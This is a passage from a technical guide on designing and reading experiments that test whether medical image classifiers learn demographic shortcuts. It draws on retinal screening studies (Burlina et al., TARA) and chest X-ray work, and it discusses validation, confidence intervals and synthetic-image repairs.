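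Age and scanner matter among healthy patients too, because either could become a second shortcut. In the photoacoustic data, the healthy volunteers averaged 66 years old and the diseased patients 72. Bender and colleagues also found that a network could perfectly tell apart the two machines of the same model, even after the researchers had corrected the known artefacts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends checking whether some diagnoses come mainly from particular hospitals. In a missing-cell experiment, this check should cover all four cells. If most of group 1 came from one hospital, the classifier may have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the group.

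Matching shrinks the dataset, because the scarcest kind of patient limits its size. The version of the CheXpert X-ray collection that *Change is Hard* uses has six demographic groups and two diagnoses, which makes twelve cells. The smallest cell holds 506 of the 167,093 training images. A set with twelve equal cells could therefore contain at most 6,072 images, less than 4% of the total, and matching on age or scanner would reduce that further. Matching on traits closely tied to the attribute can also undermine the test by lowering separability. For example, men and women of the same height and build may be harder for a network to tell apart.

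### Choosing a model without leaking the missing cell

Researchers usually train a network several times with different settings, save it at several points during training, and keep the version that does best on a *validation set*, which contains patients from neither the training set nor the test set. The network never trains on these patients, but they still affect which version the researchers test.

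The validation set should therefore lack the same cell as the training set. Ten saved versions of a classifier might fit the training data equally well but detect between 40% and 70% of the diseased patients in group 1. If the validation set includes such patients, the researcher will tend to keep the version that detects 70%. The experiment would then underestimate how often ordinary training produces the shortcut, because a developer without such patients couldn't have made that choice. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) calls validation on data like the test set "oracle" validation, as opposed to in-distribution validation on data like the training set.

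In-distribution validation tends to select models that use the shortcut. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains that a model that doesn't fully exploit a bias will score lower on validation data with the same bias, so choosing by average accuracy tends to reject it. *Change is Hard* measured the effect on six collections of images and text. Choosing by overall validation accuracy gave a model whose worst-group accuracy was 15 points lower, on average, than that of the best available model. On CheXpert the gap was 31 points. Choosing by the lower of the accuracies on diseased and healthy patients reduced the average gap to 1.8 points, without using the attribute.

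That criterion gives less protection when a cell is empty. In the invented example, the disease-only rule correctly classifies 80% of diseased and 80% of healthy patients. On validation data without diseased patients from group 1, the mixed rule correctly classifies 80% of diseased and 90% of healthy patients. The lower figure is 80% for both rules, so they tie on the criterion, but the mixed rule has higher overall accuracy, at 85% compared with 80%.

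A bias towards the shortcut is acceptable in an experiment about ordinary training, since developers with unbalanced data face it too. Researchers should fix the selection rule in advance and use it for all five sets. They should do the same for the threshold, and should not set it using patients from the missing cell.

Bender and colleagues avoided most of this selection by tuning their settings once, on balanced data, and then training every network with those settings for a fixed number of passes through the data. This makes the networks easy to compare. However, the settings came from data with all four cells, so they may be better suited to a network that recognises disease than settings tuned on unbalanced data would be.

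Each validation set consisted of the patients left over after the researchers drew the training set. When the training set was fully confounded, the validation set therefore included patients from cells that were empty in training. The researchers used the validation patients to adjust the networks' probabilities, but weighted them in the same proportions as the training data, so patients from those cells had a weight of zero.

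If the rare cells are small rather than empty, validation is noisy. With 160 validation patients and φ = 0.75, each rare cell has ten patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by ten percentage points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts under such conditions and found that the shortage of rare images made validation an unreliable way to choose models and settings.

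Test results can also influence how the model is trained. If researchers look at the gap between groups on the test set, change the training and test again, they are using the test set for validation. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends not using the test set until all decisions are final, and getting a new one if it has already influenced them.

### Class weights

When one diagnosis is rare, researchers often make errors on it count for more in training. Counting errors on diseased patients twice adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds the classifier is trained to predict in both groups. In the set with three cells of 400, this weight makes up for having half as many diseased as healthy patients, but it doesn't change the difference between the groups. The log-odds for the group with no diseased patients remain at minus infinity. Bender and colleagues similarly warn that balancing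 the diagnoses overall doesn't guarantee a fair classifier.

Weighting each cell separately, by contrast, can effectively balance the training data. In the set with 525 and 75 patients per cell, counting each error on the rare cells seven times cancels the 1.95 exactly. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) describes a related method, which corrects the classifier's outputs using the share of patients in each cell. Researchers studying ordinary training should leave such corrections out. The corrections also cannot repair a missing-cell set, because the empty cell has no patients to weight. *Change is Hard* found that rebalancing the training data helped against spurious correlations, but not when the test data had attributes that were absent from training.

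### Repeated runs and enough test patients

Two networks trained on the same images can differ, because training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. In *Change is Hard*, three runs of ordinary training on CheXpert averaged 41.7% accuracy on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A three-point gap between one network trained on a balanced set and one trained on a missing-cell set would therefore be weak evidence that the difference in training sets caused it.

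Bender and colleagues trained five networks for each association strength and drew a new sample of patients each time, so their results also reflect chance differences between samples. They then averaged the five networks' predictions. This gives steadier results but can hide the fact that, say, two of the five networks relied on the shortcut, so each network's errors are worth reporting too.

More runs do not make up for too few test patients. If the true sensitivity in a cell is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 16 test patients, 8 points with 100 and 4 points with 400. Bender and colleagues had 16 test patients per cell. Even for their networks trained on balanced data, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity between the two machines ran from −0.19 to 0.44. A test of that size can detect a near-total failure but not a moderate one. Testing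 all the networks on the same patients helps somewhat, because an unusually difficult patient then affects every network.

The test set doesn't need equal numbers of patients in each cell. Pan and colleagues note that the average of the four cell accuracies equals the accuracy on a balanced test set, so researchers can keep every test patient and average by cell afterwards.

The balanced training set imposes the tightest limit on size. The missing-cell set uses no diseased patients from group 1, but the balanced set and the mirror image each need 300, none of whom can be in the test set. With 100 test patients per cell, the design requires at least 400 diseased patients from group 1 and 700 patients from each of the other cells, or 2,500 in total, plus any for validation. If group 1 has only 200 diseased patients available, the researcher has to shrink all five training sets.

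## Reading the errors group by group: a retinal screening experiment

Burlina and colleagues removed one cell from the training data of their retinal classifier and reported its errors separately for each skin group. Their results show how to recognise a possible shortcut, which is easy to miss in a single summary number.

The photographs came from EyePACS, a public collection of 88,692 retinal images from 44,346 people. Each image has a grade for diabetic retinopathy, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). The researchers counted grades 2 to 4 as serious enough for a referral, or *referable*, and grades 0 and 1 as healthy, so a few of the "healthy" eyes have mild retinopathy. They took a standard network that already worked on other images and trained it further on these photographs:

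| Images | Lighter, healthy | Lighter, referable | Darker, healthy | Darker, referable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 5,330 | 10,660 | 5,330 | 0 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They used twice as many referable images as healthy ones from the lighter-skinned group to keep the two diagnoses equally common overall. The validation set also had no referable images from the darker-skinned group, so nobody could use such images to choose between versions of the network.

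### How the researchers assigned skin groups

The public version of EyePACS doesn't record race or skin tone, so the researchers inferred each person's group from the retina. One clinician sorted 1,555 images into lighter-skinned, darker-skinned and uncertain. She relied on three signs that are more common in people of African descent: a darker background, wider arteries, and a larger "cup" (the hollow in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye). The researchers discarded the uncertain images, trained a network on the remaining labels, and used it to label the rest of the collection. The network agreed with the clinician on 89% of validation images. The clinician labeled every test image herself.

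This procedure almost guarantees that the disease classifier can detect the attribute. A network of the same type produced most of the skin labels from the photographs alone, so the disease classifier could in principle learn the same distinction.

The drawback is that "darker-skinned" here means having a retina that looks typical of darker-skinned people, which isn't quite the same as having darker skin. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) measured the background colour of the retina in 44,320 people in the UK. People with darker skin had darker retinas on average, but the ethnic groups overlapped widely. Even a person's left and right eyes often differed somewhat in colour (the correlation was 0.79), so they could end up in different groups.

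The size of the missing cell also suggests that the darker-skinned group is not limited to African Americans. Burlina and colleagues learned after the experiment that about 1.3% of the people in EyePACS are African Americans with referable retinopathy. That is at most about 1,150 images, counting both eyes of each person. But they had classed 6,391 images of referable retinas as darker-skinned, so most of these must come from people who are not African American. An earlier version of the paper, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics* (2020), called the groups "whites" and "blacks". The later terms, "lighter-skinned" and "darker-skinned", fit the data better.

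### What skin group alone could achieve

The training and validation images have the same proportions as the earlier missing-cell set of 1,200 patients, so φ is again −0.58. A rule that calls every lighter-skinned patient referable and every darker-skinned patient healthy therefore classifies 75% of those images correctly, compared with 50% of the test images.

The next table compares the classifier with this rule and with a mixed rule, which keeps the classifier's predictions for lighter-skinned patients and labels everyone else healthy.

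| | Sensitivity, lighter | Specificity, lighter | Sensitivity, darker | Specificity, darker | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin group only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Mixed rule | 85% | 61% | 0% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Actual classifier | 85% | 61% | 35% | 86% | 66.75% |

The classifier falls between the mixed rule and a rule that treats both groups alike. It missed 65 of the 100 referable eyes in the darker-skinned group, compared with 15 in the lighter-skinned group. But some of what it had learned about the disease carried over to the darker-skinned group, where it flagged 35 of 100 referable eyes and only 14 of 100 healthy ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

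### Why the accuracy gap looks small

Burlina and colleagues used accuracy as their main measure of fairness. Accuracy was 73.0% for lighter-skinned patients and 60.5% for darker-skinned ones, a gap of 12.5 points. The gap in sensitivity was 50 points.

The two figures differ so much because half of the test images in each group are referable, which makes accuracy the average of sensitivity and specificity. The classifier's sensitivity was 50 points higher for lighter-skinned patients, but its specificity was 25 points lower. The higher rate of false alarms in this group partly offset the higher rate of missed disease in the other, leaving an accuracy gap of (50 − 25) / 2 = 12.5 points.

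How much they cancel depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Suppose the same classifier screened a population in which 20% of each group had referable retinopathy:

| Share with referable disease | Accuracy, lighter | Accuracy, darker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the actual test set) | 73.0% | 60.5% |
| 33.3% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 20% | 65.8% | 75.8% |

At 20%, the classifier's accuracy would be ten points higher for darker-skinned patients, but it would still miss 65% of their referable disease. At one third, the accuracies would be equal. The classifier is the same in every row, so accuracy can't show whether a classifier makes the same kinds of errors in both groups.

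A stricter standard, *equality of odds*, requires both sensitivity and specificity to be the same in every group. Burlina and colleagues defined it but chose accuracy because it was the most widely used measure. More recent audits often report both overall performance and error rates. For example, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports how far chest X-ray classifiers depart from equality of odds, how often they miss disease, and their AUROC for each group.

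### The pattern to look for

The direction of the errors is more informative than their total. The classifier flagged 124 images as referable in the lighter-skinned group (85 correctly and 39 wrongly) and 49 in the darker-skinned group (35 correctly and 14 wrongly). Both groups had 100 referable eyes, so a classifier that ignored skin group should have flagged about the same number in each.

The sign of a demographic shortcut in this test is fewer alarms, both true and false, in the group whose diseased patients were missing from training. The classifier made far fewer mistakes on healthy dark retinas than on healthy light ones. If it simply found dark retinas harder to read, we would expect more mistakes on dark retinas, whether healthy or diseased. Every dark retina in the training data was healthy, which would encourage the classifier to label dark retinas healthy.

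The other half of the signature is the high number of false alarms in the lighter-skinned group, where two thirds of the training images were referable. The classifier wrongly flagged 39 of that group's 100 healthy eyes.

Differences in severity don't explain the pattern. The 100 referable test eyes in each group had similar grades, with 67 at grade 2 in the darker-skinned group and 68 in the lighter-skinned group. Among the healthy test eyes, 20 in the darker-skinned group had mild retinopathy, compared with ten in the lighter-skinned group. If anything, this difference should have led to more false alarms among darker-skinned patients.

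On this test set, the correlation (φ) between skin group and the classifier's output is −0.38. A value of 0 would mean that alarms were equally common in both groups, and −1 would mean that the output could be predicted from skin group alone.

Comparisons of alarm rates between groups depend on the threshold. With a very low threshold, a classifier flags nearly everyone, and the difference between groups almost disappears. Glocker and colleagues therefore set each chest X-ray model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of the patients without the disease, with all groups pooled, and then compared each group's rates of true and false alarms at that threshold. If both rates are lower in one group, its scores have shifted downwards.

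### More than a change of threshold

A network could produce this pattern even if it recognised disease equally well in both groups. Subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds of disease for every darker-skinned patient would be enough, and training on this data favours that adjustment. It has the same effect as requiring stronger evidence before flagging these patients.

As in the earlier example with ten patients, such a shift would not change the within-group AUROC. The ROC curve, which plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every threshold, would also stay the same, as *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes.

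In the retinal experiment, however, the within-group AUROC was 0.18 lower for darker-skinned patients. The classifier was worse at ranking referable eyes above healthy ones in that group, which a uniform shift in the group's scores can't cause.

A rough calculation shows how much of the sensitivity gap a shift could explain. Suppose the scores in each cell are normally distributed with the same spread. For lighter-skinned patients, a sensitivity of 85% means that the average score of referable eyes is 1.04 standard deviations above the threshold, and a specificity of 61% means that the average score of healthy eyes is 0.28 below it. The two averages are therefore about 1.3 standard deviations apart. For darker-skinned patients, the same calculation gives −0.39 + 1.08, or about 0.7.

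If the threshold alone had moved, the distance would have stayed at 1.3, and raising the threshold until specificity reached 86% would have lowered sensitivity from 85% to about 59%. Actual sensitivity was 35%. On these assumptions, the threshold shift accounts for roughly half of the 50-point gap, and poorer separation of referable from healthy eyes accounts for the rest. The assumptions are crude, and the AUROCs they imply, roughly 0.82 and 0.69, differ somewhat less than the reported ones.

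The poorer separation has at least two possible causes. The network may not have learned to recognise damage against a dark background, or it may use a shortcut that affects some patients more than others. For example, it might lower the score slightly for a fairly dark retina and a lot for a very dark one. A damaged, very dark retina could then score below a healthy, fairly dark one, which would reduce the AUROC within the group. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from the AUROC gap alone and need further comparisons.

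### How precise the figures are

With 100 images in a cell, the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 35% is

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.35 ± 0.093

or about 26% to 44%. For the difference between two groups, the variances add:

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) = 0.50 ± 0.117

The sensitivity gap therefore lies between about 38 and 62 points. The interval is about 13 to 37 points for the 25-point specificity gap and 3 to 22 points for the accuracy gap. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the sensitivity gap, but the estimate of its size is imprecise. These formulas treat the images as independent, but EyePACS contains two images per person, so the true intervals are wider if the test set includes many pairs of eyes.

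Burlina and colleagues had 6,291 more images of referable eyes from the darker-skinned group that they had not used in training. The classifier flagged 38.5% of them, with a confidence interval of 37.3% to 39.7%. This is close to the 35% from the small test set, so an unlucky choice of 100 images is an implausible explanation for that result.

The narrow interval doesn't account for errors in the skin labels, which a network assigned in this larger set. Suppose a tenth of the images belonged in the lighter-skinned group and the classifier caught 85% of those. A true sensitivity of 35% on the rest would then show up as 40%. Such mislabeling makes the problem look smaller than it is. The larger set also contains only one cell, so it can confirm the low sensitivity but provides no new estimate of the gap between the groups.

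Small test groups are a common problem. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, note that the confidence intervals for minority groups are often wider than the bias an audit is meant to detect. They tested COVID-19 classifiers on synthetic chest CT scans of minority patients instead. The groups ranked in the same order of performance on the synthetic scans as on a large set of real scans. A missing-cell test also depends on the size of the gap between groups, however, and matching the order doesn't guarantee that the synthetic scans match the size.

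### Filling the empty cell with synthetic images

Burlina and colleagues also tried to repair the classifier by generating the missing images. They trained an image generator, StyleGAN, on the same unbalanced photographs. StyleGAN produces each picture from a list of numbers, w. They generated about 120,000 synthetic retinas, then trained a second network to estimate from w alone whether a retina looked like a darker-skinned person's. They trained it only on synthetic retinas that appeared healthy, so it could not use disease as a clue to skin group.

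They could now darken a retina in small steps:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η∇J(wₖ)

J measures how far the second network's estimate is from 1, where 1 means certainty that the retina belongs to a darker-skinned person. ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers J and makes the retina look more typical of darker-skinned people. η sets the size of each step. The aim was to change the signs of skin group without changing the damage or the layout of the blood vessels.

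The researchers tried two methods. *Darkening* started from 10,660 synthetic retinas that the original classifier had classified as referable. *Adding disease* started from synthetic dark retinas and moved w towards referable disease instead. For each method they trained a new classifier with 10,660 images in every cell, using the healthy photographs twice to reach that number. Making the cells equal in size reduced φ to 0.

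| | Original | Darkening | Adding disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lighter | 73.0% | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy, darker | 60.5% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Sensitivity, lighter | 85% | 74% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, darker | 35% | 56% | 58% |
| Specificity, lighter | 61% | 83% | 66% |
| Specificity, darker | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| AUROC gap | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity on the 6,291 extra images | 38.5% | 52.6% | 49.8% |

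Adding disease shrank the accuracy gap from 12.5 points to 0.5, but sensitivity was still 78% for lighter-skinned patients and 58% for darker-skinned ones. The accuracies were nearly equal because specificity was 19 points higher for darker-skinned patients, which offset the 20-point gap in sensitivity. The classifier still raised fewer alarms, both true and false, among darker-skinned patients, so the signature was weaker but still present.

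Darkening left a larger accuracy gap, 7.5 points, but came closer to equality of odds, with a sensitivity gap of 18 points and a specificity gap of only three. It also had higher overall accuracy and caught more of the 6,291 extra images. A developer who chose between the two methods by their accuracy gaps would pick the one with more unequal errors.

Both methods helped less on the larger set than on the small one. Darkening raised sensitivity by 21 points on the 100 test images but by 14 on the 6,291 extra ones. Adding disease raised it by 23 and 11 points, respectively. The larger set gives the better estimate of the benefit. About half of the referable eyes in that set still went undetected.

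The synthetic images also can't account for all of the improvement. Using the healthy photographs twice gave the lighter-skinned group as many healthy as referable images, which removed the imbalance that encouraged over-diagnosis in that group. This may partly explain why false alarms among lighter-skinned patients fell from 39 to 17 with darkening. It can't fully explain the drop, because adding disease used the same numbers of images and false alarms fell only to 34. A classifier trained with the healthy photographs doubled but no synthetic images would have shown how much each change contributed.

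A more basic limit is that the method assumes the disease looks the same in both groups, because StyleGAN was not trained on any images of referable dark retinas. Burlina and colleagues acknowledge that some diseases look different between groups, and that real images would then be necessary. They also observed that darkening mostly changed pigment and had less effect on the arteries or the optic disc.

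Later work on chest X-rays has also had mixed results. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), classifiers trained first on synthetic X-rays had a 19.3% smaller gap in missed disease between the best and worst groups, averaged across datasets. But the overall performance gap between groups hardly changed on test images from the same source as the real training data.

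### TARA

The same research group later combined synthetic images with a second technique. Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA* (short for "training and representation alteration"), added a rival network during training. The rival receives the classifier's internal features and the true diagnosis, and tries to predict the patient's skin group. The classifier's training objective rewards correct diagnoses and also rewards making the rival fail:

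objective to minimise = error in the diagnosis − β × the rival's error in predicting the group

A larger β puts more weight on removing information about the group. The rival gets the true diagnosis because diagnosis and group are associated in the training data. If the rival didn't have the diagnosis, the classifier might have to discard information about the disease to hide the group.

On a missing-cell set, this technique can do little by itself. All the referable patients are lighter-skinned, so the rival can predict their group from the diagnosis alone, whatever the features contain. The rival therefore gives the classifier a useful training signal only on the healthy patients. Synthetic images fill the gap, but the rival might then learn to distinguish synthetic from real images instead of darker from lighter skin. Paul and colleagues therefore also tried a filtered version that withholds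 the synthetic images from the rival.

They used EyePACS again, in nearly the same proportions: 5,173 healthy and 10,346 referable lighter-skinned images and 5,173 healthy darker-skinned ones. This time they assigned the groups by measuring the colour of each retina, without a clinician. They tested the classifiers on 100 images per cell, with skin groups from the clinician's labels:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | AUROC gap |
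|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.8% | 10.5 | 0.123 |
| Separate threshold for each group | 69.8% | 3.5 | 0.123 |
| Synthetic images only | 73.3% | 7.5 | 0.055 |
| Rival network only | 76.0% | 5.0 | 0.045 |
| TARA, filtered | 78.8% | 0.5 | 0.011 |

The row for separate thresholds shows the limits of correcting a shift. Paul and colleagues chose these thresholds using validation images from all four cells, which gave this method an advantage over the others. The accuracy gap shrank to 3.5 points, but overall accuracy fell and the AUROC gap did not change.

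TARA had the best results in the table, but the margins of error for the accuracy gaps are 8 to 9 points, so the data don't establish that a gap of 0.5 points is better than one of 5.0. The researchers also tried two values of β and reported the one with the better overall accuracy, which favours the methods that use the rival network. With the larger β, accuracy fell to about 60% for the rival network alone and for unfiltered TARA.

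The missing cell wasn't strictly empty in this test either, because some retinas that the clinician would call darker-skinned counted as lighter by measured colour, and a few referable ones got into the training data. Paul and colleagues ran another test with 600 images per cell and defined the groups by measured colour, which left the missing cell empty. Ordinary training then produced an accuracy gap of only 3.5 points, and filtered TARA reduced it to 0.2.

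The ordinary classifier may have treated the groups less equally than the 3.5-point difference suggests. The paper gives no sensitivity or specificity for each group, so errors in opposite directions could again have cancelled out. The AUROCs are some evidence that something like this happened. They were 0.79 and 0.83 within the two groups but 0.786 for all patients together. With equal cells, the pooled AUROC is the average of the two within-group AUROCs and the two cross-group ones. It can fall below both within-group figures only if the classifier does worse when comparing patients from different groups, as it would if one group's scores had shifted.

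The same sign is much clearer in an experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Paul and colleagues trained a network to tell older from younger faces without showing it any older women. The AUROC was 0.77 for women and 0.90 for men, but 0.75 for everyone together, so it must have averaged about 0.67 for pairs of one man and one woman. Accuracy was 21.7 points lower for women than for men, and using separate thresholds for the two groups cut this gap to 0.7 points.

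### A similar test with recorded race

In *AI Fairness via Domain Adaption Application to AMD Detection*, Joshi and Burlina (2020) used the same design for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Their images came with each person's self-declared race, so it did not have to be inferred from the eye. They removed all African American patients with the disease from the training set. Accuracy was 80.5% for Caucasian patients and 63.0% for African American patients, with 77 test images per cell. On 614 further images of African American patients with the disease, the classifier detected the disease in 42.5%, which rose to 54.2% after a repair with synthetic images.

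The low sensitivity matches the diabetic retinopathy result, but the rest of the signature is uncertain because Joshi and Burlina reported sensitivity (59.1%) and specificity (84.4%) only for the two groups together. If sensitivity for African American patients in the test set was also about 42.5%, the remaining figures imply a specificity of about 83% for them and 86% for Caucasian patients. African American patients would then have had more misses but no fewer false alarms, which is weaker evidence of a shortcut. With so few images, their sensitivity could also have been 35%, which would imply specificities of about 91% and 78% and fit the signature well.

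### The missing comparison

Burlina and colleagues never trained a disease classifier on real images from all four cells. Their repaired classifiers had 10,660 images in each cell, but those in the fourth were synthetic. The experiment shows how a classifier behaves when the fourth cell is missing, but not how it would have behaved with real images there. Even with balanced training data, it might have caught fewer referable eyes among darker-skinned patients.

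The data split adds to the uncertainty. The paper describes splitting by image and doesn't mention keeping a patient's two eyes in the same set, so the network may have missed some referable eyes because it was trained on the same patient's healthy eye. The paper also reports only one classifier per training set, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The researchers had enough images for the balanced comparison. With 5,330 images in each cell, it would have contained 21,320, the same number as the original training and validation data. They only needed to replace half of the referable lighter-skinned images with referable darker-skinned ones. That would have used 5,330 of the 6,391 available and left more than 1,000 for testing. Most of the skin labels for the darker-skinned images came from a network, but so did most of the labels in the original training set.

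If a classifier trained on that balanced set had caught 80 of the 100 referable dark retinas in the test, the missing cell would explain most of the drop to 35. If it had caught only 45, something else would explain most of the 50-point gap between the groups.

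## Separating a learned shortcut from unfamiliar or harder images

Comparing a classifier trained on a missing-cell set with one trained on a balanced set shows how much harm leaving out those patients causes, but not why. A classifier that misses disease in darker-skinned patients may be using skin tone as a shortcut. Or the disease may look different in those patients, and the training data included no examples of them with the disease. Training the same network on the mirror-image and missing-group sets as well helps researchers tell these causes apart.

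### Five explanations for the same errors

Suppose a classifier trained without diseased patients from group 1 misses much of the disease in that group. There are at least five possible reasons:

- The classifier uses the attribute, and lowers the score of anyone who looks like a member of group 1.
- The disease looks different in group 1, and the training data had no examples of it there.
- The training data had too few images of group 1 of any kind, so the classifier is less reliable on all of them.
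- Images from group 1 are harder to read, or their labels contain more errors.
- Something else differs between the groups, such as age, scanner or the severity of the disease.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives an example of harder images. On a chest X-ray, breast tissue casts a shadow that can hide changes in the lower lungs, which makes women's X-rays harder to read for radiologists as well as models.

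### What each explanation predicts

In the design with 1,200 images per set, the balanced set has 600 images from group 1, the missing-cell and mirror-image sets have 300 each, and the missing-group set has none. Half the patients in every set have the disease, so the overall disease rate can't explain differences in the results.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for group 1 if it is the only thing going wrong. The numbers are invented. Each entry gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent.

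| Explanation | Balanced | Missing-cell | Mirror image | Missing-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the attribute | 80 / 80 | 44 / 97 | 97 / 44 | 80 / 80 |
| No examples of the disease in group 1 | 80 / 80 | 55 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 55 / 80 |
| Too few images of group 1 | 80 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 70 / 70 | 60 / 60 |
| Harder images or worse labels | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 | 65 / 65 |
| Something else: milder disease in group 1 | 65 / 80 | 65 / 80 | 65 / 80 | 65 / 80 |
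| Something else: classifier uses the scanner | 80 / 80 | 44 / 97 | 97 / 44 | 80 / 80 |

The first row assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the attribute shifts every score in group 1 by one standard deviation, down with the missing-cell set and up with the mirror-image set. It assumes no shift with the balanced and missing-group sets, because they contain no association between attribute and disease to learn.

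If the problem is a lack of diseased examples, sensitivity falls in the two sets without them, and there is no particular reason to expect specificity to change. If the problem is too few images, errors increase as the number of images falls from 600 to 300 to 0.

If one group's images are harder to classify, they stay harder whichever set the network was trained on, so the gap between groups should already appear with balanced training. The same is true of wrong labels in the test set, which make some correct answers count as errors. Milder disease in group 1 also causes a gap whichever training set is used, but only in sensitivity.

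The last row, in which most of group 1 was scanned on a different machine, is identical to the first, so none of the four sets can distinguish a scanner shortcut from a demographic one. If the groups aren't matched on scanner, researchers have to look separately at the members of group 1 who were scanned on the other group's machine.

Within-group AUROC helps identify the kind of failure. Under the same assumptions, it stays at 0.88 in all four sets if the classifier uses the attribute, because the shift is uniform. In the missing-cell set, it drops to 0.75 if the problem is a lack of diseased examples and to 0.77 if it is too few images. But a drop doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut that shifts scores unevenly also lowers AUROC. The mirror-image set helps here by testing whether the errors change direction, which AUROC doesn't measure.

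### Healthy images also teach what normal looks like

Comparing the missing-cell and missing-group sets may not isolate the effect of the shortcut, even though neither set contains diseased patients from group 1. If sensitivity in that group is 80% after training on the missing-group set and 60% after training on the missing-cell set, the shortcut's effect is not necessarily the extra 20 points of missed disease.

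The main objection is that the missing-cell set also contains 300 healthy images from group 1, which train the network on normal anatomy in that group. A network trained only on group 0 might misclassify some of that anatomy as disease and so flag many patients in group 1, including some diseased ones whose actual disease it hadn't detected. Adding the healthy images would correct this error, reducing both false alarms and sensitivity in group 1.

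In an invented case, the network's sensitivity in group 1 falls from 80% to 60% while its specificity rises from 50% to 80%. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC within that group would rise from 0.72 to 0.78. The network now distinguishes diseased from healthy patients in the group better, even though it misses more of the diseased patients.

Evidence for this effect comes from models that can't learn a link between group and diagnosis. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained anomaly detectors on healthy chest X-rays only. An anomaly detector gives a high score to an image that differs from its training images, and doctors can treat that score as a possible sign of disease. The researchers varied one group's share of a fixed number of training images from 0% to 100% and repeated each run ten times. They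 did this for sex and age in three public collections, and for race in one.

As a group's share of the training images fell, its anomaly scores and false alarms rose. But when Meissen and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each group in one collection, a larger share didn't improve it, so diseased patients' scores must have fallen roughly as much as healthy patients' scores. Adding healthy images of a group can therefore reduce its alarms without changing its AUROC, the same pattern a uniform demographic shortcut would produce. The effect may be weaker in an ordinary classifier, which doesn't treat unfamiliarity itself as a sign of disease.

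To capture the effect, the researchers proposed a different measure, the subgroup AUROC. At each threshold, it combines the true positive rate for all patients with the false positive rate for one group. It rose almost linearly with a group's share of the training images for sex (correlation 0.98) and age (0.97), but the correlation was weaker for race (0.68).

Two other comparisons avoid the objection, although each has a weakness of its own:

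- The balanced and missing-cell sets contain the same number of healthy images from group 1, so learning what normal looks like can't explain a difference between them. A lack of diseased examples still could.
- The mirror-image and missing-group sets both lack healthy images from group 1. If the classifier mistakes normal anatomy for disease, false alarms should be common after training on either set. If it uses the attribute, they should be more common with the mirror-image set.

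The best evidence for a shortcut would therefore combine three results. Alarms in group 1 would be rarer with the missing-cell set than with the balanced set, and more common with the mirror-image set than with the missing-group set. The within-group AUROC would be about as high with the missing-group set as with the balanced set, which would show that the signs of disease carry over from group 0 to group 1.

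### Training on one sex

Several studies have removed a whole group from the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues ran the best-known one, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained networks to detect 14 chest conditions using X-rays from men only, women only, or a mixture with 25%, 50% or 75% women. Each training set had 48,568 images, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

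The researchers gave the male and female sets the same number of images of each disease, so sex didn't predict the diagnosis. Networks trained on one sex still had a lower AUROC on the other. The researchers found the same tendency with two other types of network and in a second X-ray collection. A shortcut from sex to disease can't explain this, because the training data contained none. The result fits their explanation that male and female chests differ in structure and a network does worse on the kind it wasn't trained on.

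When one sex made up 25% of the training data, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. Group 1 also makes up 25% of the missing-cell set in the 1,200-image design, so researchers should expect somewhat worse performance on it from its smaller share alone. But a network trained on an even split did about as well on each sex as one trained only on that sex, so halving a group's images from 100% of the data to 50% had little effect on performance.

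Other single-sex experiments have found smaller effects. The models in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* showed no gap between the sexes. In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) trained COVID-19 classifiers on data with eleven sex ratios, from all men to all women, and on data from six single age ranges. The effects were small, though more consistent for age than for sex.

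The COVID-19 result is weak evidence that demographic mix doesn't matter, because all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a different collection. A network could separate the two classes by recognising where an image came from. That shortcut would work equally well for men and women, so it could hide poorer detection of the disease itself in one sex.

### Gaps that balanced training doesn't remove

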